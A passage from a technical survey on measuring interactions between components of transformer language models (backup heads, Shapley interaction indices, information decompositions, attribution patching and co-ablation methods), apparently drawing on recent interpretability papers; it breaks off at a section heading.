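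If M and its bypass can replace each other, noising M has an effect of 0 and denoising it has an effect of 1, so INT is −1. If the task needs both, noising has an effect of 1 and denoising has an effect of 0, so INT is +1. In both cases, INT has the opposite sign to I. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also define a cross-interaction, xINT, between two ablated components, which has the same sign as I.

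| Their quantity | What it compares | If either suffices | If both are needed | In terms of I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT | M's effect with a clean bypass and with a corrupted one | Negative | Positive | I = −INT |
| xINT | A's damage with B ablated and with B intact | Positive | Negative | I = xINT |

The signs differ because INT starts from the corrupted state and xINT starts from the intact model.

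INT also doesn't show which part of the model M interacts with. L10H10 has an INT of −0.37, or I = +0.37, which suggests it is redundant with something in the rest of the model. Its interaction with the three name movers is almost zero, so it does not seem to be redundant with them.

### Distance and curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact explanation of why INT is large for some components and close to zero for others. They treat the final score as a function Ψ of the residual stream at the point where M writes. Let z be the stream in the corrupted run, δM the difference between M's clean and corrupted outputs, and δB the corresponding difference in the bypass. The four runs then have the streams z, z + δM, z + δB and z + δM + δB, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

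Moving from z to z + δM changes the score by the slope of Ψ in the direction δM, added up along the way. This gives PIE. Making the same move from z + δB gives NIE. The two differ only if the slope changes as the bypass moves from its corrupted to its clean value, and the rate at which a slope changes is a second derivative. Adding up these changes over the whole parallelogram gives

INT = δM · H · δB,

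where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. As a check, let the stream be a single number starting at 0 and let Ψ be its square, which has a second derivative of 2 everywhere. With δM = 3 and δB = 4, the four scores are 0, 9, 16 and 49. INT is 49 − 16 − 9 + 0 = 24, which equals 3 × 2 × 4.

The formula also bounds the magnitude of INT by the length of δM times the length of δB times the greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram. INT is therefore small if the change of prompt barely moves M or its bypass, or if later layers respond almost linearly. These conditions aren't necessary for a small INT, since even two large moves do not interact if no later operation combines them.

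The sigmoid example is a special case because Ψ includes the choice of output scale. The sigmoid is concave above a probability of one half and convex below it, so the same two heads looked OR-like in the first row of the table and AND-like in the last.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects INT by gradually moving the outputs of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The magnitude of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, with INT becoming more negative for the name mover L9H9 and more positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6. The bound does not require this proportionality, so the result suggests that the average curvature changed little along the way.

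### How similar should the two prompts be?

If interactions depend on distance, noising and denoising should agree better when the two prompts are alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model by average NIE and again by average PIE, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical.

| Model and task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
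|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | The same names, swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium, Mary and John | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |

The second and third rows give the most informative comparison, because the model and the task stay the same. Changing only the corrupted prompts lowers the rank correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. But rank correlation measures interactions only indirectly. If noising gave every head 30 percent of its denoising effect, the correlation would be 1 despite large interactions. Rank correlation also gives the many heads that do almost nothing as much weight as the important ones.

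A corrupted prompt that is more similar to the original can hide relevant heads. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, it still repeats a name, so the four induction heads that help to detect repetition look unimportant, and none reaches the top 26 by NIE. With three unrelated names, one of these heads, L5H5, ranks second. Zhang and Nanda found a comparable effect when they changed which words they corrupted. Almost all their methods detected all three name movers when they altered the first two names in the sentence, but they missed most of these heads when they altered only the second mention of the repeated name.

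A small interaction may mean that two components work independently, or that the chosen prompts don't vary the information the components depend on. A researcher can tell which only by listing how the prompts differ and trying prompts that differ in other ways.

### What compiled models leave out

The curvature result matters for benchmarks. To test circuit-search methods, researchers need networks whose organisation they already know. One source is Tracr, which compiles short human-written programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in 129 Tracr programs from the InterpBench benchmark collection. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 in magnitude for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

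Tracr gives each program variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. M and its bypass interact only if some operation combines M's output with another value that the corruption also changes, for instance by comparing two counts. Otherwise their effects add.

A search method can therefore do well on most of these programs even if it can't handle interactions. Noising and denoising agree on those programs, so testing one component at a time is enough. Such a benchmark can catch a method that fails in the easy case, but a high score is weak evidence that the method would find backup heads in a trained model. The 30 programs with interactions are a more relevant test, and researchers could also build redundant routes into a compiled model.

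### The value that replaces a component

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the model may process the input as if it were a different one, or later layers may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

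To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss. This constant contains no information about the current input, and neither do zeros, an average or an output from an unrelated input. All four replacements therefore delete the same information, so any damage beyond what the best constant does must come from spoofing.

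On the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation. Li and Janson measured damage by how far predictions moved from the intact model's, so these percentages may change if damage is measured by logit difference. Still, spoofing seems to cause most of the damage in many standard ablations.

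Spoofing can create an interaction even when the effects of deletion are additive. Suppose removing either of two heads increases the loss by 0.1 through deletion and 0.9 through spoofing, for a total of 1. Removing both increases it by 0.2 through deletion but still only 0.9 through spoofing, because spoofing one head already disrupts the later layers. The total is then 1.1, and the interaction is 1.1 − 1 − 1 = −0.9.

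A researcher who uses optimal ablation to remove two components must decide whether to refit the constants for the joint removal, because the best constant for A may change once B is gone. Refitting both can only lower the joint damage, which in turn can only lower I. Researchers who report interactions under optimal ablation should therefore state whether they refitted the constants.

Corrupting the prompt can also produce unnatural activations. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a name with another ordinary name and adding random noise to the model's representation of the name. After they restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference recovered fully with replacement names but only to 49 percent with noise. With noise, the name movers divided their attention almost equally between the two names, which suggests that the noise had disrupted the mechanism itself.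 The partial recovery therefore may not mean that the task also needs other components to have clean inputs.

Two other papers treat zero ablation with similar caution. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits need more components to keep their performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean ablation to check whether the findings depend on zero ablation.

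Interactions don't always change much when a different replacement is used for the ablated outputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between pairs of MLPs on the year-comparison task. The largest positive interaction was +0.22 with averages and +0.19 with resampled outputs, and the only other positive one fell from +0.13 to +0.09. This was a fairly mild test, because both replacements came from the same set of prompts.

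### Averages that hide opposite signs

I is calculated by adding and subtracting scores, so its average over prompts equals the interaction calculated from the average scores. Two components can therefore look additive on average even if they interact on every prompt. For example, if half the prompts match the first row of the first table and half match the last, the average interaction in probability is zero, because +0.41 and −0.41 cancel.

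Berrington de González and Cox make the same point about averaging an effect over groups of people in which it differs, and say the average may be essentially meaningless. They cite a study in which heavy coffee drinking was associated with about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease in men but with no clear change in women, so a single figure for both sexes would not describe the association in either.

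PIE for individual heads in GPT-2 small varies a good deal across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the name circuit, the standard deviation across prompts was larger than the average PIE. The confidence intervals around the averages are narrow despite this variation because Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts.

The standard deviation of an interaction is the half-width of its confidence interval times the square root of 1,000, divided by 1.96. L11H2's interaction with the name movers averages +0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the values were normally distributed, the interaction would be negative on about a fifth of the prompts. L10H10's averages −0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. Some of this spread must come from the random names in each corrupted prompt. But L10H10 may still act as a backup on some sentences and do the opposite on others,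 which could also produce an average near zero.

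## Can one number per pair separate redundancy from synergy?

Suppose three components are interchangeable, so that the score is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 if all three are missing. Ablating any one or two of them does no damage, so every pairwise interaction in the intact model is 0 − 0 − 0 = 0. A researcher who tested every pair would find perfect additivity, even though any one of the components is enough for a full score.

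The redundancy becomes visible once the third component, C, is ablated, because A and B then form an ordinary OR pair and I = +1. With four interchangeable components, a researcher would have to ablate two before the remaining pair showed any interaction. A pairwise interaction near zero therefore doesn't rule out redundancy, because the experiment may have left other spares intact.

### Averaging over contexts

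One remedy is to measure the pair many times, with different sets of other components ablated, and combine the results into one index. The usual indices come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the components are the members and the score is the earnings.

Let v(T) be the score when only the components in T are present, out of n in total. The interaction of i and j in context T is

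Δ(i,j | T) = v(T and i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T).

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) call Δ a discrete derivative in *Faith-Shap*. It uses the presence-based sign convention, so it is positive for an AND-like pair and negative for an OR-like pair. When T contains all the other components, Δ equals −I(i,j).

The Möbius interaction uses only the empty context, in which everything except the pair is ablated. For a set S of any size it is

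a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

which for a pair gives Δ(i,j | ∅). The full list of Möbius interactions loses no information, because the score of any set is the sum of a(R) over all its subsets R. But the list has 2^n entries.

The Shapley interaction index averages over every context:

SII(i,j) = Σ [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δ(i,j | T),

where t is the number of components in T. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain the weights with a random process. Fuse i and j into one component, put all the components in random order, and measure Δ with only those before the fused pair present. Every context size from 0 to n − 2 then gets the same total weight.

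Their own Shapley–Taylor index keeps i and j separate in the random order and uses the components that come before both of them. For a report that covers single components and pairs, this gives

STI(i,j) = (2/n) × Σ Δ(i,j | T) / C(n − 1, t),

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. Few components come before both i and j, so small contexts get more weight. If the report also covers triples, each pair gets only its Möbius interaction and the triples take up the rest.

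For the three interchangeable components, Δ is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when C is ablated and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 when C is present. The Shapley interaction index weights these two contexts equally and gives −1/2 per pair, while the Shapley–Taylor index weights them 2/3 and 1/3, respectively, and gives −2/3. Both indices detect the redundancy that I misses.

They do worse at identifying the arrangement. The table compares four ways a score of 1 can depend on three components. A positive number means OR-like in the I column and AND-like in the other three.

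| The score is 1 if | I(A,B), intact model | Möbius | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is present | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Any two are present | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1/3 |
| All three are present | −1 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/3 |
| C is present, with A or B | +1 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/3 |

Each column fails to distinguish some cases. The Shapley interaction index is −1/2 in both the first and last rows, although A and B depend on C only in the last. Shapley–Taylor is +1/3 whether the task needs any two components or all three, while I has opposite signs in these two cases. When any two components suffice, the sign of Δ depends on whether C is present, so the Shapley interaction index averages +1 and −1 to zero.

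The average also depends on contexts far from normal operation. In a model with 144 heads, the Shapley interaction index measures a pair's interaction with, on average, half of the other heads missing. The result may be weak evidence of how the pair behaves in a working model.

Mathematics alone doesn't determine which index to use. Dhamdhere and colleagues require the single and pair scores to add up to the difference between the full score and the empty one. Their index meets this condition in the first row, with 1 for each component and −2/3 for each pair. The Shapley interaction index does not, because its three single scores of 1/3 add up to 1 and its negative pair scores bring the total below 1. But Tsai and colleagues point out that many pair indices satisfy both this condition and the other standard conditions. They propose choosing the single and pair scores that best approximate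 the score of every subset. For the first row, this again gives −1/2 per pair.

### The three-way XOR theorem

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed score per pair is the wrong kind of measure. Their main example is a model that computes the XOR of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. They replace each missing bit with a random one, so the average output is 1/2 if any bit is missing, whatever the others are, and the correct 0 or 1 if all three are present.

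All single and pairwise Möbius interactions are therefore zero, and the triple's interaction is +1/2 or −1/2. By the theorem, some indices, including Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, give 0 for each pair, while others, including the Shapley interaction index, give +1/4 or −1/4.

Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 0 only if the researcher also computes triples, and then the triple holds the whole effect. If the calculation stops at pairs, both indices spread the three-way effect over the pairs. Shapley–Taylor then gives each pair ±1/6, by the formula above, and Faith-Shap gives each pair ±1/4. So the researcher misses the three-way effect only by computing the triples and then ignoring them.

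The sign of the pair score is a more serious problem. The score is +1/4 when the correct output is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0, although the model does the same computation in both cases. Anyone who reads positive scores as synergy and negative ones as redundancy would call the mechanism redundant on half the inputs.

Aghilar and colleagues state that the theorem establishes an exact failure on this example, not a universal impossibility. The example contains no redundancy, so it shows how pair scores misrepresent a three-way effect but not how they mix redundancy with synergy. The case in which any two of three components suffice shows that mixing more directly.

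Their alternative gives each component three numbers. They measure how much adding component i lowers the loss in every context, and define

- uniqueness U as the smallest gain in any context,
- redundancy R as the gain in the empty context minus U,
- synergy S as the largest gain in any context minus the gain in the empty context.

For each XOR input, the gain is 1/2 when the other two are present and 0 otherwise, so (U, R, S) = (0, 0, 1/2). For each of three interchangeable components, the gain is 1 when no other component is present and 0 otherwise, which gives (0, 1, 0). The profile therefore shows the redundancy that the pairwise interactions did not show.

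It fails in the last row of the table, where the task needs C along with either A or B. Adding B to the empty context gains nothing because C is missing, but adding B to C gains 1. B's profile is therefore (0, 0, 1), or pure synergy, even though A can replace B completely.

Aghilar and colleagues also define two numbers for each pair. Pair synergy is the largest positive Δ in any context, and pair redundancy is the size of the most negative Δ. In the last row, A and B have a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0. When any two components suffice, both numbers are 1, whereas the Shapley interaction index is 0. Using two numbers can therefore preserve positive and negative effects that cancel in an average. But a maximum shows only that some context produces the effect, and that context may be far from the intact model. With many contexts, measurement noise also pushes both maxima above zero.

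The paper reports that, in trained networks that compute XOR, the combined size of its measures was up to 411 times the pair score. The theorem gives a synergy of 1/2 and a pair score of 1/4, a ratio of only 2. Most of the reported ratio must come from something else, perhaps positive and negative pair scores cancelling across inputs.

### Ten heads of the name circuit

Aghilar and colleagues then applied their method to GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. They chose ten heads: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, one induction head, one duplicate-token head and one previous-token head. They ran all 1,024 combinations of these heads on five samples of 30 prompts and used the negative logit difference as the loss.

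A combination here is the set of heads that remain active, and each excluded head outputs its own average over sentences with unrelated names. Synergy therefore means that a pair is AND-like, and redundancy means that it is OR-like.

They repeated the analysis with 26 heads, which have too many combinations to run them all. The table gives the average synergy and redundancy for each kind of pair.

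| Pairs | Synergy, ten heads | Redundancy, ten heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

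The result for induction and S-inhibition heads is the most convincing. Their interaction is strongly AND-like in both analyses, as expected of successive stages in a chain, and this agrees with the negative interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in the intact model. The redundancy between duplicate-token and induction heads is also plausible, because both signal that a name has occurred twice, but in the ten-head analysis the evidence for it comes from a single pair.

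In the ten-head table, synergy outweighs redundancy among both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, although the caption describes pairs with the same role as dominated by redundancy and the appendix states that this prediction holds. Redundancy comes out slightly ahead only in the 26-head analysis, which counts L10H10 as a fourth name mover. The label for these pairs thus depends on which other heads the researcher varies.

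The ten-head results contain another inconsistency. In the appendix, the most synergistic pair, an induction head and an S-inhibition head, has a synergy minus redundancy of +0.193. But the four pairs of that kind average about +0.38, and the highest value can't be lower than the average.

Aghilar and colleagues also describe L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 as almost invisible to activation patching, because each gains little or nothing when it is the only active head of the ten. In their experiment, L9H9 recomputes its output while the S-inhibition heads are ablated, so it lacks their signal, and its gain is −0.05. In the usual patching experiment, by contrast, denoising L9H9 has a large effect because the inserted output already contains the earlier heads' results.

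The same dependence also makes the backups hard to identify. None of the ten heads is a documented backup, but the larger set includes six heads that Aghilar and colleagues label as backups, and five of them have more synergy than redundancy. L11H2, the backup that responded most strongly to the loss of the name movers in earlier measurements, has a synergy of 0.76 and a redundancy of 0.19. This is probably because backups also depend on the S-inhibition signal, just as B depends on C in the last row of the first table.

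The two heads with the highest redundancy are the negative name movers, at 3.07 and 2.70. They lower the correct name's logit, so they can't stand in for a name mover. L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.05 when it is the only active head of the 26, but lowers it by 2.02 in its worst context. Its redundancy score, R, is the distance between these two effects, 3.07. A component can therefore have high redundancy because its effect turns harmful in some context, even if it can't replace any other component.

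### What an observer could learn from the activations

Synergy and redundancy have another meaning in information theory, where they describe how much the activations of two components reveal about some target. Mutual information, written MI, measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits it into four parts:

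MI(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

The redundant part is available from either variable alone, and the synergistic part only from both together. The information in X₁ alone is the redundant part plus what is unique to X₁, and the same goes for X₂. Together with the total, which is the sum of all four parts, this gives three equations for four unknowns, so we need a separate definition of one part to find the others. Chicharro and Panzeri (2016), in *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain*, report that researchers accept the general framework but disagree about how to measure redundancy, and that some of the proposed axioms contradict each other.

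Co-information, the older measure, equals redundancy minus synergy, so the two can cancel, as they can in a single signed number for ablations. Suppose X₁ holds the bits a and b, X₂ holds a and c, and the target consists of a and the XOR of b and c. Both variables supply a, which is one bit of redundancy, and only together do they supply the XOR, which is one bit of synergy. The co-information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0.

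Even a perfect decomposition of activations would not measure ablation interactions. A backup that always outputs zero in the intact model carries no information, so it has no redundancy with the primary, yet the two have a positive interaction. If two heads carry identical information about the answer but no later component uses it, their activations are redundant, but ablating both does no damage.

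Information measures also can't distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate. Suppose two independent inputs each equal 1 with probability 0.5. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, prove from their axioms that redundancy is zero whenever an intervention makes the inputs independent. Their formulas give 0.31 bits unique to each input and 0.19 synergistic bits for both gates. Another common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts of information that each input alone gives about the output, which yields 0.31 redundant and 0.50 synergistic bits for both gates. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one gate into the other and leaves all the information unchanged. But the ablation interaction is +1 for one gate and −1 for the other, because ablation treats presence and absence differently.

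Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, argues that a causal decomposition has to start from interventions. Jansma replaces mutual information with the largest change in the average outcome that setting a variable or group of variables can cause. The redundant part is the smaller of the two variables' individual effects, and the synergistic part is the effect that only a joint intervention adds.

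In an OR gate whose inputs are each 1 with probability p, setting one input changes the average output by 1 − p, because the output depends on that input only when the other is 0. Setting both can change the output by 1. The redundant part is therefore 1 − p and the synergistic part is p. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the gate goes from 90 percent redundant to 90 percent synergistic.

An ablation study normally starts with every component present, which corresponds to p close to 1. Jansma's method would then classify a component and its perfect backup as synergistic, because the outcome changes only when both are removed. This use of "synergistic" is consistent, but it is the opposite of calling an OR pair redundant.

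### Does removing a "synergistic core" measure synergy?

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, computed synergy and redundancy from activations and then ran ablations. They had models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families generate 100-token answers and recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every token. For the DeepSeek model, they used expert modules instead of heads. Expert modules are blocks the model activates selectively.

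For each pair of heads, they decomposed the information that the heads' current values give about their next values. Synergy is the information that the pair carries only jointly at both the current token and the next, and redundancy is the information that both heads carry at both tokens. They averaged each measure over all the pairs a head belongs to, ranked the heads on both averages, and subtracted one rank from the other.

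Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and those in early and late layers as the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

The measure captures little of what a head contributes to an answer. A head that writes "Mary" and one that writes "John" have the same value if their output vectors are equally long. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification. The measure's target is also the two heads' own next values rather than the model's prediction, so two heads can score as synergistic without affecting the same answer.

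In the ablation test, the researchers removed heads or experts one after another and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. Removing the most synergistic components first changed the predictions more than removing components in random order, which they tried five times, and this held in all four models. In a second test, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones.

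These results show that the ranking helps predict which heads matter, but not that the high-ranking heads interact, because neither test compares the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages. If each middle-layer head did more damage when removed alone, the same curves would appear even if all the effects were additive. The random sets also come from every layer, so part of the difference could reflect the general importance of the middle layers. Drawing random sets from the same layers would test that explanation. Ablating the top-ranked heads separately as well as together would show whether their interactions are negative, as they should be for AND-like components.

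## How can hidden backups be found without testing every combination?

Ablating a model's components in every possible combination would expose any backup, because some combination removes everything else that can do the same job. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form too many combinations to test. Gong and colleagues ablated each head once, on 48 prompts, in 2.9 seconds on a single GPU. At that speed, about 0.02 seconds per ablation, testing larger sets of heads would take the following times.

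| Heads ablated together | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 2.9 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
| 4 | 17.2 million | 4 days |
| 8 | 3.8 trillion | 2,400 years |
| Any number | 2.2 × 10^43 | 10^34 years |

Testing every pair is easy in a model this small and would take about a day for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. But testing pairs isn't enough when a component has more than one spare, because the effects of ablating any two of three interchangeable components look additive. Circuit discovery has a similar problem: *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that an exact search for the smallest circuit is intractable, so researchers use approximations.

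The number of heads involved can be large. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed some of the answers, and in 85.5 percent of those cases ablating any single head left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the share was 35.3 percent. An answer changes only when its lead over the alternative disappears, and single ablations still lowered that lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Many small additive contributions could therefore produce the same pattern, so these figures don't prove that the heads can replace each other.

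### Sampling combinations

If most interactions are close to zero, a researcher can ablate random sets of heads and fit a model with only a few interaction terms to the results. *ProxySPEX* (2025) does this for Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), the search used 5,000 ablations for each group of three layers. Three layers contain 96 heads and 4,560 pairs, so this takes about as many ablations as testing each pair once, but it can also detect interactions among larger sets of heads. Interactions accounted for more of the fitted variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

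The fit also reduces noise. Calculating Möbius interactions directly can amplify small errors, according to *SPEX* (2025), which describes a related method. Calculating one among ten components requires adding and subtracting 1,024 scores. If the errors in those scores are independent, the result is 32 times as noisy as a single score.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* leaves out interactions. With 300 ablations across all 1,024 heads, it found five mathematics heads about as well as *ProxySPEX* did with 500 ablations across 96 heads. A model without interactions may be enough to find important heads, but it has no term for one head replacing another.

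Random ablations can still carry information about interactions, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, show for a simple case. Suppose a researcher ablates each component with probability p, then compares the average damage in runs with and without component i. If only pairs interact, the expected difference is

D({i}) + p × Σ I(i,j),

where the sum runs over all other components j. Kramár and colleagues treat the second term as bias, but a researcher could also use it to search for backups. If the estimate for i rises when p increases, i has positive interactions on balance. Opposite signs can cancel, however. A backup name mover may interact positively with the name movers and negatively with the S-inhibition heads it depends on.

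### Estimating every effect from gradients

Ablating one component at a time can itself be too expensive if the components are single neurons. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward runs and one backward run. For each component, it multiplies

(output on the corrupted prompt − output on the clean prompt) × gradient of the loss with respect to that output.

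Attribution patching is accurate if the loss changes linearly with a component's output. Kramár and colleagues identify two common cases in which it badly underestimates an effect, and their modified method, AtP*, corrects for both.

Gradient estimates can miss an effect when attention is saturated. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one position, a small change in its scores hardly moves the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could move the head's attention elsewhere. AtP* therefore recalculates the softmax with the changed scores and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

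The other case arises when a component's direct effect and the response of later layers nearly cancel, as they do in self-repair. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.00 and one later layer responds with −0.90, so the total effect is 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the response is 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

GradDrop, the part of AtP* that addresses cancellation, repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds the sizes of the 12 estimates and divides by 11. In the example, blocking the responding layer gives 1.00, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is 1.10/11 = 0.10, so the head no longer looks unimportant. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B whose low rankings GradDrop corrected.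 Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects.

GradDrop can therefore help find a primary component whose loss the rest of the model repairs. It doesn't reveal a backup that is inactive while the primary is present, because blocking a gradient leaves the primary's output in place. Kramár and colleagues evaluate their estimates against the effect of changing one component in the intact model. That effect is zero for a completely dormant backup, so even a perfect estimate would not reveal it.

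Other corrections have the same limit. Edin and colleagues modify the gradient to raise the estimated importance of attention scores whose effects are hidden by softmax redistribution. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the response of later layers, and adds a second-derivative term to correct it. The paper notes that more accurate estimates for single components do not by themselves make a circuit complete.

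### When components cover for each other

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) gives an example of how redundancy can make gradients and ablations disagree. Ye trained small transformers with 16 heads and four MLPs to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than those in training. The gradient measure was the average size of the gradient with respect to each component's weights, which is cruder than attribution patching. Ranking components by this measure correlated with ranking them by single ablation at 0.72 on reversal, but only 0.27 on sorting. In one of the ten sorting runs, the correlation was −0.18.

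Ye calls components that rank much higher by gradient than by ablation "Gradient Bloats". On a sorting task, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

This ratio overstates the interaction, because it divides the joint damage by the average damage from removing one head rather than by the sum of the separate damages. Going by Ye's counts, there were about 3.5 such heads per run, so their separate damages would add up to about 11 points, and the joint damage would be about four times that. The results also varied a lot between runs. In one run, the joint drop was 73 points, although removing a single head slightly improved accuracy on average. In another, the joint drwas 14 points and the average single drop was 9, so the joint drop was smaller than two average single drops combined. Accuracy here counts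 a list as correct only if every number is right, so some of the excess could come from this way of scoring.

Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components, but the components matter a great deal as a group. Their high gradient ranking therefore isn't simply wrong, and ablating them one at a time undervalues them. Neither measure shows that the components can compensate for each other.

### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

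Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are indistinguishable from irrelevant components in the intact model. Let q be 1 when the primary is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b be the activation of a backup. Suppose the model's logits are

base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w,

where w is the change in the logits that supports the right answer. A second component, n, has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula at all.

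In the intact model, q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 for any b. Ablating b therefore has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. The ablation effect and gradient of n are also zero. If b is also 1, b and n have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score based only on these measurements must rank them equally. Once the primary is ablated, the bracket equals b. Ablating b then removes w entirely, while ablating n still has no effect.

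The second derivative with respect to b alone is also zero, so it would not reveal the backup. The mixed derivative with respect to q and b is −1, which shows that the effect of b depends on q.

The proof covers measurements of one component at a time. It doesn't rule out finding backups in the intact model by comparing components or using knowledge of the task. Gong and colleagues could identify most of the backup name movers from how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers, or from how much they attended to the right name. Real backups may also be partly active, which can make them easier to detect.

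### Removing the known components first

Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation is a five-step method for finding components that become more important after a chosen set is removed.

1. Choose a primary set S, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate every other head u alone and record how the model's logits change.
3. Ablate the whole of S and record the new logits.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each u again and record the further change.
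5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

The size of a change takes every token in the vocabulary into account, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer. If v(i) is the change in token i's logit and p(i) is the token's probability in the intact model, the size is

Σ p(i) × (v(i) − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift common to all logits, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. The weights give more influence to tokens that the intact model considers likely.

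Applied to the name movers, the method needs 283 ablation runs over the prompts, because there are 141 other heads. Measuring each head's pairwise interaction with each name mover would take 567 runs.

The change in a head's effect contains its interactions with every subset of S. If S consists of A and B, then in terms of damage

D({u,A,B}) − D({A,B}) − D({u}) = I(u,A) + I(u,B) + I(u,A,B),

where the last term is the three-way interaction. With a larger S, the right side contains u's interaction with every nonempty subset of S. Gong and colleagues prove this by splitting the joint damages into interaction terms. Every term without u appears in both D({u,A,B}) and D({A,B}) and cancels, and subtracting D({u}) removes u's own effect. The method measures the total without measuring the separate terms.

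If any one of three components A, B and u can do the task alone, both pairwise interactions with u are 0 and the three-way interaction is +1. The total is +1, so removing A and B together exposes u as a backup that no pairwise test in the intact model would find. If the task needs any two of the three, the pairwise interactions are +1 each and the three-way interaction is −2. The total is then 0, so removing both A and B doesn't expose u, which can't do the task alone. Removing only A would give u a growth of +1. The choice of S therefore determines which backups the method can detect.

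The ranking also uses the size of an effect and ignores its sign. In the earlier head-by-head measurements, L11H2 went from harmful to helpful once the name movers were removed, but its effect shrank, so a growth score based on those averages would be negative. Gong and colleagues used a different replacement and the whole vocabulary, so L11H2 might not rank low in their experiment.

### Does it find the backup name movers?

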